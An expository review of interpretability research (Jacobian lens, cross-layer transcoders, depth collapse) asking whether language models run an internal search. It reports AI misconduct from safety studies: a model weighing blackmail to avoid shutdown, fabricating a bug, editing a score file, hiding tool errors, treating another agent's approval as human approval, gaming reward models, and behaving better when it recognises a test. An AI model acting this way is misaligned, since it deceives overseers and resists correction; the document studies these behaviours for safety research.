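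They then applied CLTs made for the original Gemma to the finetuned version. If a CLT reconstructs the finetuned model's activations badly, the finetuned model may be computing something that the original didn't. The largest changes were in layers 20 to 23. Two features in earlier layers were active in the finetuned model on every prompt tested but never in the original, so they may be part of the mechanism that hides the use of hints.

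The pattern of reconstruction errors was almost the same whether the hint was right or wrong (correlation 0.971). Singhal and Kumar seem to go too far in taking this as proof that the mechanism conceals hints regardless of their content, because finetuning also changed the format of the model's answers, and those changes would look the same with either kind of hint. They report that the hint-specific part of the signal was about ten times smaller than the total change, and that the CLTs couldn't distinguish reading a hint from harmless format changes.

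Even a clean signal would not have shown whether the model had an internal optimizer, because a model can exploit hints by copying the suggested answer without comparing options. An inspector could use this method to decide where to look for a learned objective or a search, but would still need graphs and interventions to find out whether either was there.

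## What developers report from inside their 2026 models

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a large study of models much newer than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most of its experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5, and others use Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

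The researchers wanted to know which internal representations a model can put into words, and they found that the model also reasons with these representations without writing anything down. They weren't looking for an optimizer, but if a model compares options within a forward pass, these representations are a promising place to look for that comparison.

### The Jacobian lens

Their main tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It takes the residual stream at one token and one layer and ranks the words that this activity makes the model more likely to output, immediately or later.

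To build it, the researchers measure how small changes spread through the model. If one number in the residual stream at layer ℓ goes up slightly, the numbers in the final layer's residual stream change slightly too, both at the same token and at later ones. The table of all these effects is a Jacobian matrix. The researchers compute it for tokens in 1,000 passages of text and take the average:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over passages, tokens t and tokens t′ from t onwards

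where h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t. To read an activation h, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ) h))

Here norm rescales the vector, W_U is the matrix that produces the logits, and softmax turns them into probabilities.

The averaging matters because the same activation can have different effects in different texts. Suppose a model is asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has. An activation representing a spider makes "8" more likely on that prompt, but in most other texts about spiders it would make "spider" more likely. The average therefore captures its effect on "spider" but little of its effect on "8".

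An older method, the logit lens, leaves out the matrix J and applies the last steps directly to an earlier layer. It works well in late layers but often gives meaningless fragments in earlier ones, because a model doesn't represent concepts in the same directions in every layer. Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with the logit lens on six sets of prompts with known hidden steps. The J-lens recovered those steps more reliably on all six, by a modest margin on two and a large one on the other four.

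The same matrix gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. Researchers can replace one concept with another by measuring how much of each concept's vector the activation contains and swapping the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, if the "spider" vector is (1, 0, 0), the "ant" vector is (0, 1, 0) and the activation is (3, 0.5, 7), the swap produces (0.5, 3, 7). Real J-lens vectors aren't perpendicular, so separating the two amounts takes a slightly longer calculation.

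### The J-space and learned features

There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions in the residual stream, so adding up enough of them could reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as only the activations that a few J-lens vectors (usually at most 25) can produce when added with positive weights. The J-space part of an activation is the closest such combination. This part accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

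The J-space also has interesting content only in the layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. In roughly the first third, the lists of words are mostly noise, and in the last few layers, they are just predictions of the next token.

Unlike SAE and CLT features, J-lens vectors don't require training a separate network, and they come labelled with a word. But the J-lens can only name concepts that have a single token. For "blackmail", it gives the fragment "black", so a reader has to guess the rest.

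The two approaches also cover different parts of a model. At most about 15% of the features in an SAE pointed largely along a few J-lens vectors, excluding features that mainly trigger the next word. Features outside the J-space often tracked details such as section headings or the first digit of a page number in a citation. When Gurnee and colleagues built an attribution graph from J-lens vectors, most of the influence on the output came from what those vectors did not capture, so the graph was much less complete than one built from learned features.

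The J-lens can still help researchers interpret those features. One SAE feature was most active on passages about physics and mathematics and seemed to represent technical writing. Its J-lens words included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and the passages turned out to include hoaxes and April Fools' papers. The feature was also active in a staged blackmail scenario. When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote that the scenario was a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28.

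### Reasoning in silent steps

The study's basic test of silent reasoning resembles the Dallas example. The model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and "spider" appears in the J-lens partway through. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model answered "6".

They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original. The answer changed to match the replacement 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

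The "spider" vector might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. If so, swapping "spider" for "ant" should work at the same depth as swapping "8" for "6". The animal swap took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the number.

A further experiment compared the J-space with the rest of the activation. For each hidden step, the researchers derived a direction without using the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. They then split this direction into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it alone changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, but in only 6% when the researchers also held the concept's J-space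 activity at its original level, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the J-space.

Some calculations involve more than one hidden step. On the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answers 49, and the J-lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. The researchers tested this order in Sonnet 4.5 by substituting 63 for each intermediate result. Replacing 42 changed the answer to 70 (63 + 7), and replacing 21 changed it to 133 (63 × 2 + 7). Replacing the idea of doubling with tripling also changed the answer to 70 (21 × 3 + 7). Swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to take place elsewhere.

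This is a clearer sequence of steps within one forward pass than any of the language model attribution graphs described earlier. It bears on the fourth of the five questions, whether a process repeats or follows consequences several steps ahead, because the model can evidently use the result of one operation in the next. But the sum fixes every step in advance, so the model doesn't have to propose alternatives or decide which is better.

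Some evidence also suggests that different processes can use the same representation. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's representation of "France" with that of "China", it answered three different prompts with China's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with numbers. A shared format would be useful to a general-purpose search, but these questions only required the model to retrieve facts.

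### What Sonnet 4.5 loses without the J-space

To find out what the J-space is needed for, the researchers blocked most of its content. At every token, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors in a range of layers and removed the part of the activation along each. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would mainly impair its reasoning and not its ability to say the answer.

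With the widest range of layers blocked, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. It could still classify the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. But it did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 on translation, summaries, analogies, quiz questions and sonnets. Its accuracy on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because it could keep intermediate results in the text.

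Another experiment suggests that a model can use the same information in two ways. The researchers gave it passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that flexible reasoning depends on the J-space and automatic processing doesn't. The experiments support some division, but the labels "flexible" and "automatic" explain less than they seem to. The researchers say it isn't always obvious which tasks will need the J-space, and suggest that "automatic" could be defined as not needing it. That would make their conclusion partly true by definition.

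If a model searched internally over options it can name, we would expect the search to depend on the J-space, because the J-space seems to be used for holding a concept and applying a new operation to it. Blocking the J-space would then be a useful test for such a search. The study's 14 tasks don't provide that test, because a model could do badly on any of them for reasons other than losing the ability to compare options.

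### Planned words, choices and ruled-out answers

The J-lens also detects planned rhymes. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the word "fight" was active at the start of the second line, which the model ended with "the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the model wrote "morning light". The planned word therefore influenced the word before it, as in backward planning.

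Anthropic's summary of the study, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), says that swapping the planned word changes the whole line. The example in the full paper describes a smaller change, from "coming fight" to "morning light". That could be preparation for a two-word phrase, which Hanna and Ameisen also found occasionally in open models. Claude 3.5 Haiku provided stronger evidence that a plan can affect a whole line.

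An experiment with an explicit choice comes closer to showing a comparison of alternatives. The prompt contained a history of choices between A and B, ending in A, and a statement that the latest result had made the model happy or sad. The model was asked to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. The J-lens showed words such as "repeat" after a happy result, and it showed "switch" and "change" after a sad one. Swapping these words between the two prompts reversed the model's choice in both directions.

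The J-space clearly carried the decision here, but the model may not have estimated how well each option would turn out. A simple rule to repeat after success and switch after failure would give the same results. The prompt mentioned both strategies, but only the one that suited the result was strongly active. If the model compared them, it had already done so or did so somewhere the J-lens didn't show.

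One of the smaller experiments may be more relevant to scoring. The researchers wrote sentences that implied a country without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They then asked the model to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the earlier part of the J-space, between 38% and 54% of the way through the model, hardly affected the model's ability to name France. But it made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. Removing another country's vector had a much smaller effect.

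Here the model seems to use a representation of a possible answer to rule that answer out. This is a basic form of checking a candidate against a requirement, which none of the couplet experiments showed. It is still much less than search, because the model has only one answer to exclude, and a learned connection that lowers the probability of "France" when the prompt contains "not" would be enough. The experiment doesn't show that the model rates the remaining countries or goes back to try another.

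Sonnet 4.5 may also detect when a choice conflicts with its preferences. The researchers asked it to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and lower food costs, then started its answer for it with the option it normally rejected. Immediately afterwards, "BUT" became strongly active in the J-lens. It was much weaker when they started the answer with the model's preferred option or with a factual mistake, so surprise alone doesn't seem to explain it.

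Scoring options would require, among other things, a signal that depends on how an option compares with the model's preferences. Here, though, the researchers had already chosen the option, and the signal didn't reverse that choice. In 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for the option it had been given. Gurnee and colleagues report no intervention on "BUT", so its role is unknown. A similar signal would be more relevant to an optimizer if it appeared before the model made a choice, and if suppressing it led the model to choose an option it would otherwise reject.

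Readers can also easily read too much into a list of active words. After the model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the J-lens showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". These were different words for the same general subject, not rival answers. When the model read unrelated words, only about six of those already read were active at once across the relevant layers, and only one or two in any single layer.

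Even when two active words are real alternatives, the model can settle on one without evaluating them. The researchers gave the model an artificial input halfway between two countries. Early layers reflected the mixture. From about a third of the way through the model, the activations usually settled sharply on one country, although nothing in the task made it the better choice.

A more basic limitation is that the J-lens lists words without showing how they relate. If a model did score two plans, the lens might show a word for each plan and a word such as "better", but not which plan was better.

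### Strategy, concealment and awareness of being tested

Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-lens to examine worrying behaviour, some of it from Anthropic's own pre-release checks. The first case is a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 handles a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. The J-lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" while the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" during the shutdown announcement. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" also appeared, which suggests that the model recognized the situation as staged.

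The researchers tested the last of these findings by removing a set of words connected with tests and fiction from the J-space. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. The unaltered model had not attempted blackmail in any of 180 runs, but the altered model did so in 13. Recognizing the test was therefore one reason for the model's good behaviour, though in most of the altered runs it still refused on ethical grounds. The published comparison doesn't include a model that had lost an equal number of unrelated words, so some of the effect could come from general disruption.

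This intervention didn't test the words that look most like planning, such as "leverage." That concept could be part of a plan, but a model would also need it to understand an email about an affair. Any weighing of options is easier to see in what the model wrote. In some of the altered runs, it reasoned that blackmail was its only workable option. The model wrote out that comparison over many tokens, which doesn't show that it made a similar one within a forward pass.

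The table lists the other production-model cases. Anthropic had already discussed the search-results case in the Opus 4.5 system card, which describes its tests of the model. The Opus 4.6 cases come from Anthropic's pre-release checks.

| Model | What it did | Words in the J-lens | Intervention on those words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Ignored search results that someone had fabricated | "fake", "injection", "fraud" | None reported |
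| Opus 4.6 | Failed to find a software bug, then decided to insert one and present it as real | "panic", "fake" | None reported |
| Opus 4.6 | Edited a file of scores instead of improving the system | "manipulation", "realistic" | None reported |
| Opus 4.6 | Replaced a tool's wrong result without saying so | "hiding", "secret" | None reported |
| Opus 4.6 | Had another AI agent approve its action and treated this as human approval | "fake", "fraud", "unsafe" | None reported |

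These readings could be very useful for deciding which transcripts people should examine. They suggest that the model represents what is wrong with its behaviour, sometimes before its text shows any sign of the problem, but they don't show how it chose that behaviour. A model that fabricates a bug out of habit could represent "fake" just as easily as one that first compared fabrication with admitting failure.

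The J-lens also detected signs of the planted goal in the model trained to please reward models. At the start of its answers, "reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 words even for ordinary questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared there in a model without the goal. This fits the earlier CLT result but adds no evidence about how the goal leads to a particular response.

A second specially trained model shows why such words are hard to interpret. Its developers first trained it on documents about ways to cheat at programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning, during which it learned to cheat. When it later answered ordinary coding requests, the J-lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "trick". Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a sign of deceptive intent. But many of these words already appeared after the training on documents, before any reinforcement learning.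 The documents may have given the model an intention to cheat or just made it associate coding with cheating.

Another test with Opus 4.6 resembles OpenAI's example of a model that gave an even number to please a grader. The prompt contained a reward function that scored even numbers higher, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 answered 42. An AI agent then used the J-lens to investigate whether the model had recognized that its answer met a hidden goal. The agent found words such as "reward" and "rejection" but concluded that the evidence was only suggestive. The same agent did much better with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences. But the researchers had used that tool's results to decide which answers were correct, so the comparison favoured it.

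### Changing what the model considers

The study's training experiment is relevant to Wentworth's proposal to change a model's internal target directly. The researchers took unfinished tasks from Haiku 4.5, added a question asking the model to reflect, and trained it to reply with relevant ethical principles. They trained it only on these replies, not on how to finish the tasks.

The model then behaved more honestly on new tasks in which nobody asked it to reflect. In one test, it had to report progress after an agent fabricated a software bug. Its dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "ethical" and "truth" had become more active in the J-space. When the researchers removed 176 related vectors, the score rose to 0.22, while the untrained model's score didn't change. On a second test of deception, removing the vectors reversed a smaller part of the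 improvement.

Changing which concepts are active can therefore change what a model does in a wide range of situations. This control is more general than training each response separately, but it doesn't retarget a search. A concept such as honesty could make honest responses more likely by association, and the researchers didn't identify a process that uses honesty to rate possible responses.

### Commentaries and reproductions

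Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop global workspace theory, which the study's title refers to. The theory holds that many specialized processes in the brain work unconsciously, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace they can all use. Dehaene and Naccache call the study's discovery a landmark in consciousness research, but several of their reservations also matter for internal search.

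An estimate of 25 active concepts in the model's workspace seemed high to Dehaene and Naccache, because human working memory usually holds three or four items. Later experiments suggested that many of the 25 are aspects of the same idea. A workspace that holds only a few separate ideas could still support search, but the model would have to consider options a few at a time or represent them in some other way.

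They also point out that the J-space largely lacks the kind of self-sustaining feedback activity seen in the brain. Unlike the Sokoban network, a transformer can revise its internal computation only across successive layers, or by outputting text and continuing from it.

Dehaene and Naccache say a conscious system should also monitor itself, which includes estimating how likely its own states are to reach a goal. This estimate is close to the scoring step in the definition of an internal optimizer. They see only preliminary signs of self-monitoring in the study, such as the model recognizing that someone is testing its ethics. That is different from estimating whether a plan will succeed.

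Outsiders can check some of the results because Anthropic released its code and prompts. In the commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicates some findings on an open model. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, reports a smaller reproduction with Gemma 3 4B. On a prompt about the animal that spins webs, "spiders" was the top J-lens word in layers 22 to 24 of 34, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This supports the claim that the J-lens can reveal hidden steps at earlier layers than the logit lens, but the test used only one prompt and no intervention.

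*J-Space* also cautions that the swaps had mixed results and did not give perfect control, and that blocking the J-space more heavily could make the model's text less coherent.

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found an internal optimizer or ruled one out. They also decline to claim that every sophisticated plan must appear in the J-space, partly because a misaligned behaviour could become so well practised that it no longer uses the J-space.

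## How these tools could miss an optimizer

Researchers have found targets inside language models, and sometimes rival candidates, but no clear sign of a step that scores the candidates and picks the best. Perhaps the models take no such step, or perhaps they do and the tools can't show it. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are weak at capturing computations that take several steps, as a search does, and at capturing what models do on unfamiliar problems, where a search is most useful.

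### When a CLT skips a step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests CLTs on a tiny network whose algorithm is known, because the researchers set its weights by hand. It computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

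g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Neuron e outputs 1 when a is true and b is false, because 1 − (−1) − 1 = 1. For every other combination the sum is negative, and ReLU turns it into 0. The other three neurons work the same way, so either e or f is active when the first XOR is true, and either g or h when the second is. The second layer has one neuron,

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

which outputs 1 only if both XORs are true. If a and d are true and b and c are false, for example, e and h are both 1, so i is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

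The CLT reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but with a strong enough sparsity penalty, it had no active features in the second layer. Four of its first-layer features were each active for one of the four inputs whose answer is "true", and wrote the outputs of both layers directly. Four others were active when one of the XORs was false. Together they formed a lookup table that produced i directly from the inputs, whereas in the real network i depends on the first layer's results, and the network can't compute the answer without the second-layer neuron. A per-layer transcoder did recover the second step, because it has to reconstruct each layer's output from that layer's own input.

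The sparsity penalty encourages this fault, known as depth collapse. The penalty for an active feature depends on the length of all its decoder vectors strung together, and this length grows slowly as the feature writes to more layers. In the example above, suppose a CLT uses one feature to write e and h and a second to write i. Their lengths are √2 and 1, which add up to about 2.41. A single feature that writes all three has a length of √3, or about 1.73. Both versions reconstruct the network perfectly, so training prefers the cheaper one. (This leaves out the tanh in the penalty, which brings it closer to a count of active features and so favors the single feature even more.)

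A search could disappear from the attribution graph in the same way. Suppose a model scores two words on how well they fit a rhyme and a subject, then picks the word with the higher score. A CLT might learn a feature that activates on this combination of rhyme and subject and outputs both the scores and the winning word. The graph would then lead from the prompt to the answer with no comparison step, just as it would if the model had stored the answer. The direct graph for "Austin" therefore doesn't rule out that the model made a comparison and the CLT folded it into a feature.

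A CLT could hide only a limited amount of computation this way, because the shortcut needs features for each combination of conditions. The toy network has only 16 possible inputs, and eight features covered them all. A model that searched in millions of different situations would produce more combinations than 30 million features could cover. The CLT would then have to represent some of the intermediate steps or reconstruct them badly, leaving large error nodes. Depth collapse therefore seems more likely to hide a short, common comparison than a long search.

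### Signs of depth collapse in language models

Nobody knows the true algorithm a language model uses, so the evidence from language models is indirect. If cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) shift computation into early layers, those layers should have more active features than later ones. The researchers trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model, with 10,000 features per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer.

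They then built attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B with an existing CLT and an existing set of per-layer transcoders. The prompts were memorized passages, ordinary internet text and examples written for the test. The published account gives the number of prompts as both 60 and 45. With per-layer transcoders, every layer contributed a similar amount to the output. With the CLT, nearly all of it came from the first two layers. Different groups had trained the two tools, which could explain some of the gap, but it is hard to believe that the model does almost everything in two of its 26 layers.

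One prompt shows how this can change the explanation. The MIT software license contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma predicts "sell" with near certainty. In the per-layer graph, one group of features promoted forms of "sell", and another promoted present-tense verbs as a general rule for continuing such a list. The second group was also active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing it made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented license. The CLT had no counterpart to this group, and in its graph the model appeared to have simply memorized the text.

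The steering results support the per-layer explanation. Still, the researchers acknowledge that the CLT's explanation of this prompt could be correct, which would mean the per-layer transcoders added an intermediate step that the model doesn't take. A tool that can add steps could also make a stored association look like an internal optimizer's search.

One reader of the toy example asked whether a skipped step matters when a single layer could have computed the same function. Georg Lange, one of the researchers, replied that a cross-layer transcoder is meant to explain how the original model solves a task, and this model uses two steps. Another reader cared about unfaithful circuits only if they led to wrong predictions on new kinds of input, and suggested testing the network on numbers other than 1 and −1. Lange liked the test but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement. Two programs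 can multiply any pair of numbers correctly while using different methods, such as repeated addition and long multiplication.

The second reader's standard seems sufficient for most purposes, but not for the question about internal optimizers, because the strict definition concerns the steps themselves.

### Proposed repairs

The most direct fix would penalize each feature separately for every layer it writes to, so that the penalty for writing to nine layers would be about nine times the penalty for writing to one, instead of three times. The researchers had not tried this when they proposed it. A reader who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how the active features were spread across layers, and found the training harder to tune. Another suggestion is to let a feature write only to the next few layers, perhaps five. This would prevent the longest shortcuts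 but not short ones, and a search with a few steps could still fit within those layers.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes how a CLT chooses its active features. For each token, the new version keeps a fixed number of the strongest features from all layers combined. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with 36 layers, it left 27.1% of the variation in the MLP outputs unexplained with 360 active features per token, compared with 32.2% and 452 features for a CLT of the usual design. In graphs for 100 prompts, researchers could trace 62% of the influence on the output back to the prompt through features alone, up from 59%.

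This is useful progress on reconstruction, but it probably doesn't fix depth collapse. The toy CLT also reconstructed its network perfectly, so a more complete graph isn't necessarily more faithful. The new design limits the number of active features without penalizing them for writing to more layers, so the incentive for shortcuts remains. Early layers still received more features than their reconstruction difficulty would suggest, which Zhuo and colleagues link to the ability of early features to write to later layers with little extra penalty.

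Until someone trains a CLT that avoids the problem, researchers can check for it by intervening on the original model. If blocking what one layer passes to a later one disrupts the behavior, the model was using an intermediate result. A graph with no features at that point omits that result.

### When a transcoder memorizes an answer

Per-layer transcoders can be wrong too. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example with a network that takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It needs two neurons per number:

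|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

If x is 3, the first neuron gives 3 and the second gives 0. If x is −3, they give 0 and 3. A transcoder trained on random lists learns this solution.

Olah then made one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the training data, at a rate of 5% in one experiment. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognized this list and returned it whole, by adding

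p × ReLU(λ p · x − b)

to the output, where λ and b are learned numbers. The reason is sparsity again. An honest description of p needs three active features, one for each 1 in the list, and the memorized description needs only one. The original network has no special treatment for p, so the transcoder was remembering something that the network computes.

The two methods agree on the repeated list but can give different answers on other lists. Suppose, as an invented example, that λ = 1 and b = 2. For p, the dot product is 3, so the feature has an activity of 1 and correctly returns p. If we double the list to (2, 2, 2, 0, 0, …), the dot product is 6 and the activity is 4. The feature would then write 4 in the first three places, where the right answer is 2.

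Olah thinks researchers underestimated this risk when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE only describes the activations, so interpretable features that reconstruct them well are a valid account of what they contain. A transcoder also provides a way of computing them, which can differ from the model's even if the reconstruction is accurate. One safeguard Olah notes is that each transcoder replaces a single step and then has to match the model's real activations. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to agree on the contents of memory after every operation would probably be the same algorithm. CLTs weaken this safeguard because features from earlier layers can supply a later layer's output.

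Familiar examples could mislead a study of search, because internet text repeats well-known puzzles, proofs and chess openings many times. A transcoder trained on that text might memorize the answer to a famous puzzle even if the model works it out afresh each time. Researchers looking for an optimizer should therefore prefer problems that are new to both the model and the transcoder. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists the effect of training data on cross-layer transcoder circuits as an open question.

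One possible remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the absolute-value network, each output depends only on its own input. The memorized feature makes the first three outputs depend on all of the first three inputs, so its Jacobian is wrong even where its output is right. When Olah penalized differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the network's, the memorized feature disappeared, although some other features remained slightly distorted. He presents the note as preliminary and doubts that a transcoder should match a real model's Jacobian exactly, since superposition would blur it. The method also compares one layer at a time, so it wouldn't by itself stop a CLT from skipping steps between layers.

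### What attribution graphs leave out

Even with perfect features, an ordinary attribution graph would omit the computation that determines where attention heads attend. Anthropic's researchers encountered this when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Haiku chose B. The graph traced this answer to features on the tokens just after "(B)", which does little to explain why Haiku chose 1945. The researchers then found three features that seemed to mark the correct option. Interventions showed that these features mattered, but the researchers could still only guess at the full mechanism.

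A multiple-choice question is about the simplest case of choosing between candidates, and the graph left out the choice. If a model compares plans by attending to the best one, its graph could be just as uninformative. The pairwise method of Kamath and colleagues can recover some of the missing information, but it isn't yet a standard part of the tools. Draye and colleagues list it as future work for their open-source library. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes CLT circuits as taking attention patterns as given.

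Graphs also show only active features by default, so rejected options are hard to find. When Haiku recognizes a famous name, features for knowing the answer switch off others that would make it decline to answer. Haiku answers because those other features are off, but they don't appear in the graph. Anthropic's researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. If a search rejected a candidate by switching off its feature, the graph would show the chosen candidate but not the rejected one. Finding the rejected candidate would take a similar comparison, perhaps with a prompt in which it is chosen.

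Error nodes are the gaps that researchers can see. In one test, someone disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled capital letters and misspellings, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The prompt was unlike ordinary text, and CLTs tend to reconstruct such prompts poorly. Search would help a model most on problems it hadn't met before, which may be where the error nodes are largest.

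These limits also affect which findings get published. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their examples a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can show. Even the successful cases capture only a small part of what the model does. The examples about rhymes and state capitals involve common words that have their own features, and attention isn't the hardest part of them to explain. A collection of such cases would include few examples of search even if the model searched often.

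Interventions on the original model correct some of these errors, but they work less well over long chains. Anthropic's researchers predicted the effects of changing a feature reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later. Lindsey and colleagues warn that an indirect path in a graph may not exist in the model, and a search with several rounds would consist mostly of indirect paths.

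### Doubts about the features

A search could also be hard to recognize because the features are too narrow. Anthropic's researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say during" feature covered only some of the contexts, and the features became more specific as the CLT got larger, an effect called feature splitting. In a related problem, feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one, so a feature for US cities might become one for "US cities except New York and Los Angeles".

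Suppose a model had one general signal for how well an option meets its target. Feature splitting could break this signal into hundreds of features, such as one for good rhymes and another for good chess moves. Each would look like a separate learned association, which would hide the evidence that the model reuses the same mechanism for new targets. Researchers can group related features by hand, but only if they already suspect that the features belong together.

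A more basic doubt is whether the features correspond to anything the model uses. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Many features were near-copies of single neurons, with closely matching encoder and decoder directions. These features accounted for about half of all feature activity in the later layers, and for more than 80% in the largest Gemma model. This is awkward because researchers adopted transcoders because they found single neurons too hard to interpret.

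The features that weren't copies of neurons were less reliable. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained million-feature transcoders from two random starting points, only about 22,000 features appeared in both, and roughly half of those were neuron copies. They also compared each transcoder's Jacobian, which describes how its output responds to small changes in its input, with that of the real MLP layer. In one Gemma model, the similarity was about 0.3 for all the features together, the same for the neuron copies alone, and 0.05 for the rest, so the rest added almost nothing to the match.

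This doesn't undermine findings such as the planned rhyme, where changing the features changed what the model wrote. But it does make failing to find a feature less informative, since another training run might have found it. Neurons may also be more useful than many researchers believed. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only a layer's most active neurons and added a small trained correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders. But transcoders were much better at representing specific two-word phrases. For about three quarters of the phrases tested, the best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself, which almost no neuron did.

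The study mostly covers per-layer transcoders, but it includes a preliminary result on two open CLTs. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron. This is consistent with the links across layers being partly artificial, as depth collapse would predict, but a real feature spread over many neurons could produce the same pattern.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small language model whose neurons can be treated as the true units that these tools should find. The model writes children's stories, and only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active at once, so most neurons have a clear meaning. They trained a transcoder and an SAE on one layer, each with as many features as the layer has neurons. On average, the best match for a neuron's output direction had a cosine similarity of 0.71 in the transcoder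 and 0.47 in the SAE, where 1 is a perfect match. This is good evidence for preferring transcoders, but it also shows that neither tool fully recovers the true units, even in a simple model built to suit them.

### The case for using the tools anyway

Critics of SAEs often point out that simpler methods work as well. The essay *EIS XIII* (2024) criticized Anthropic for showing many hand-picked examples without beating other methods on practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), whose results Shabalin and Piotrowski cite, found that SAEs did no better than logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, on 113 classification tasks. SAEs also had disappointing results in the experiments with hidden behaviors in Llama.

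These comparisons measure how well a method detects something the researcher can already describe. To use logistic regression, researchers need labeled examples with and without the property. Nobody has labeled examples of a model scoring its plans internally, so researchers searching for an optimizer need tools that can suggest what to look for. *EIS XIII* accepts that SAEs could provide useful clues.

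Der, Kamath and Thompson, in *Anthropic Fellows Program*, describe roughly how Anthropic uses these tools. Researchers typically start with conversations in which a model behaved in a worrying way, then look for the features that were active. These features often point to a more general tendency in the model, such as recognizing that it is being tested. Researchers can then use the features to monitor other conversations or to build attribution graphs.

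Using an imperfect tool this way is sensible because later experiments can correct a bad hypothesis. But an investigation that begins with worrying behavior will miss an optimizer whose behavior looks normal, which is the most dangerous kind according to the 2019 account of deceptive alignment.

### Seeing an optimizer that isn't there

The tools can also seem to show an optimizer that isn't there. The labels people give features can be wrong even in arithmetic, where researchers can test every input. Anthropic's researchers at first thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. People will probably make more of these mistakes with features they label "goal", "plan" or "evaluation".

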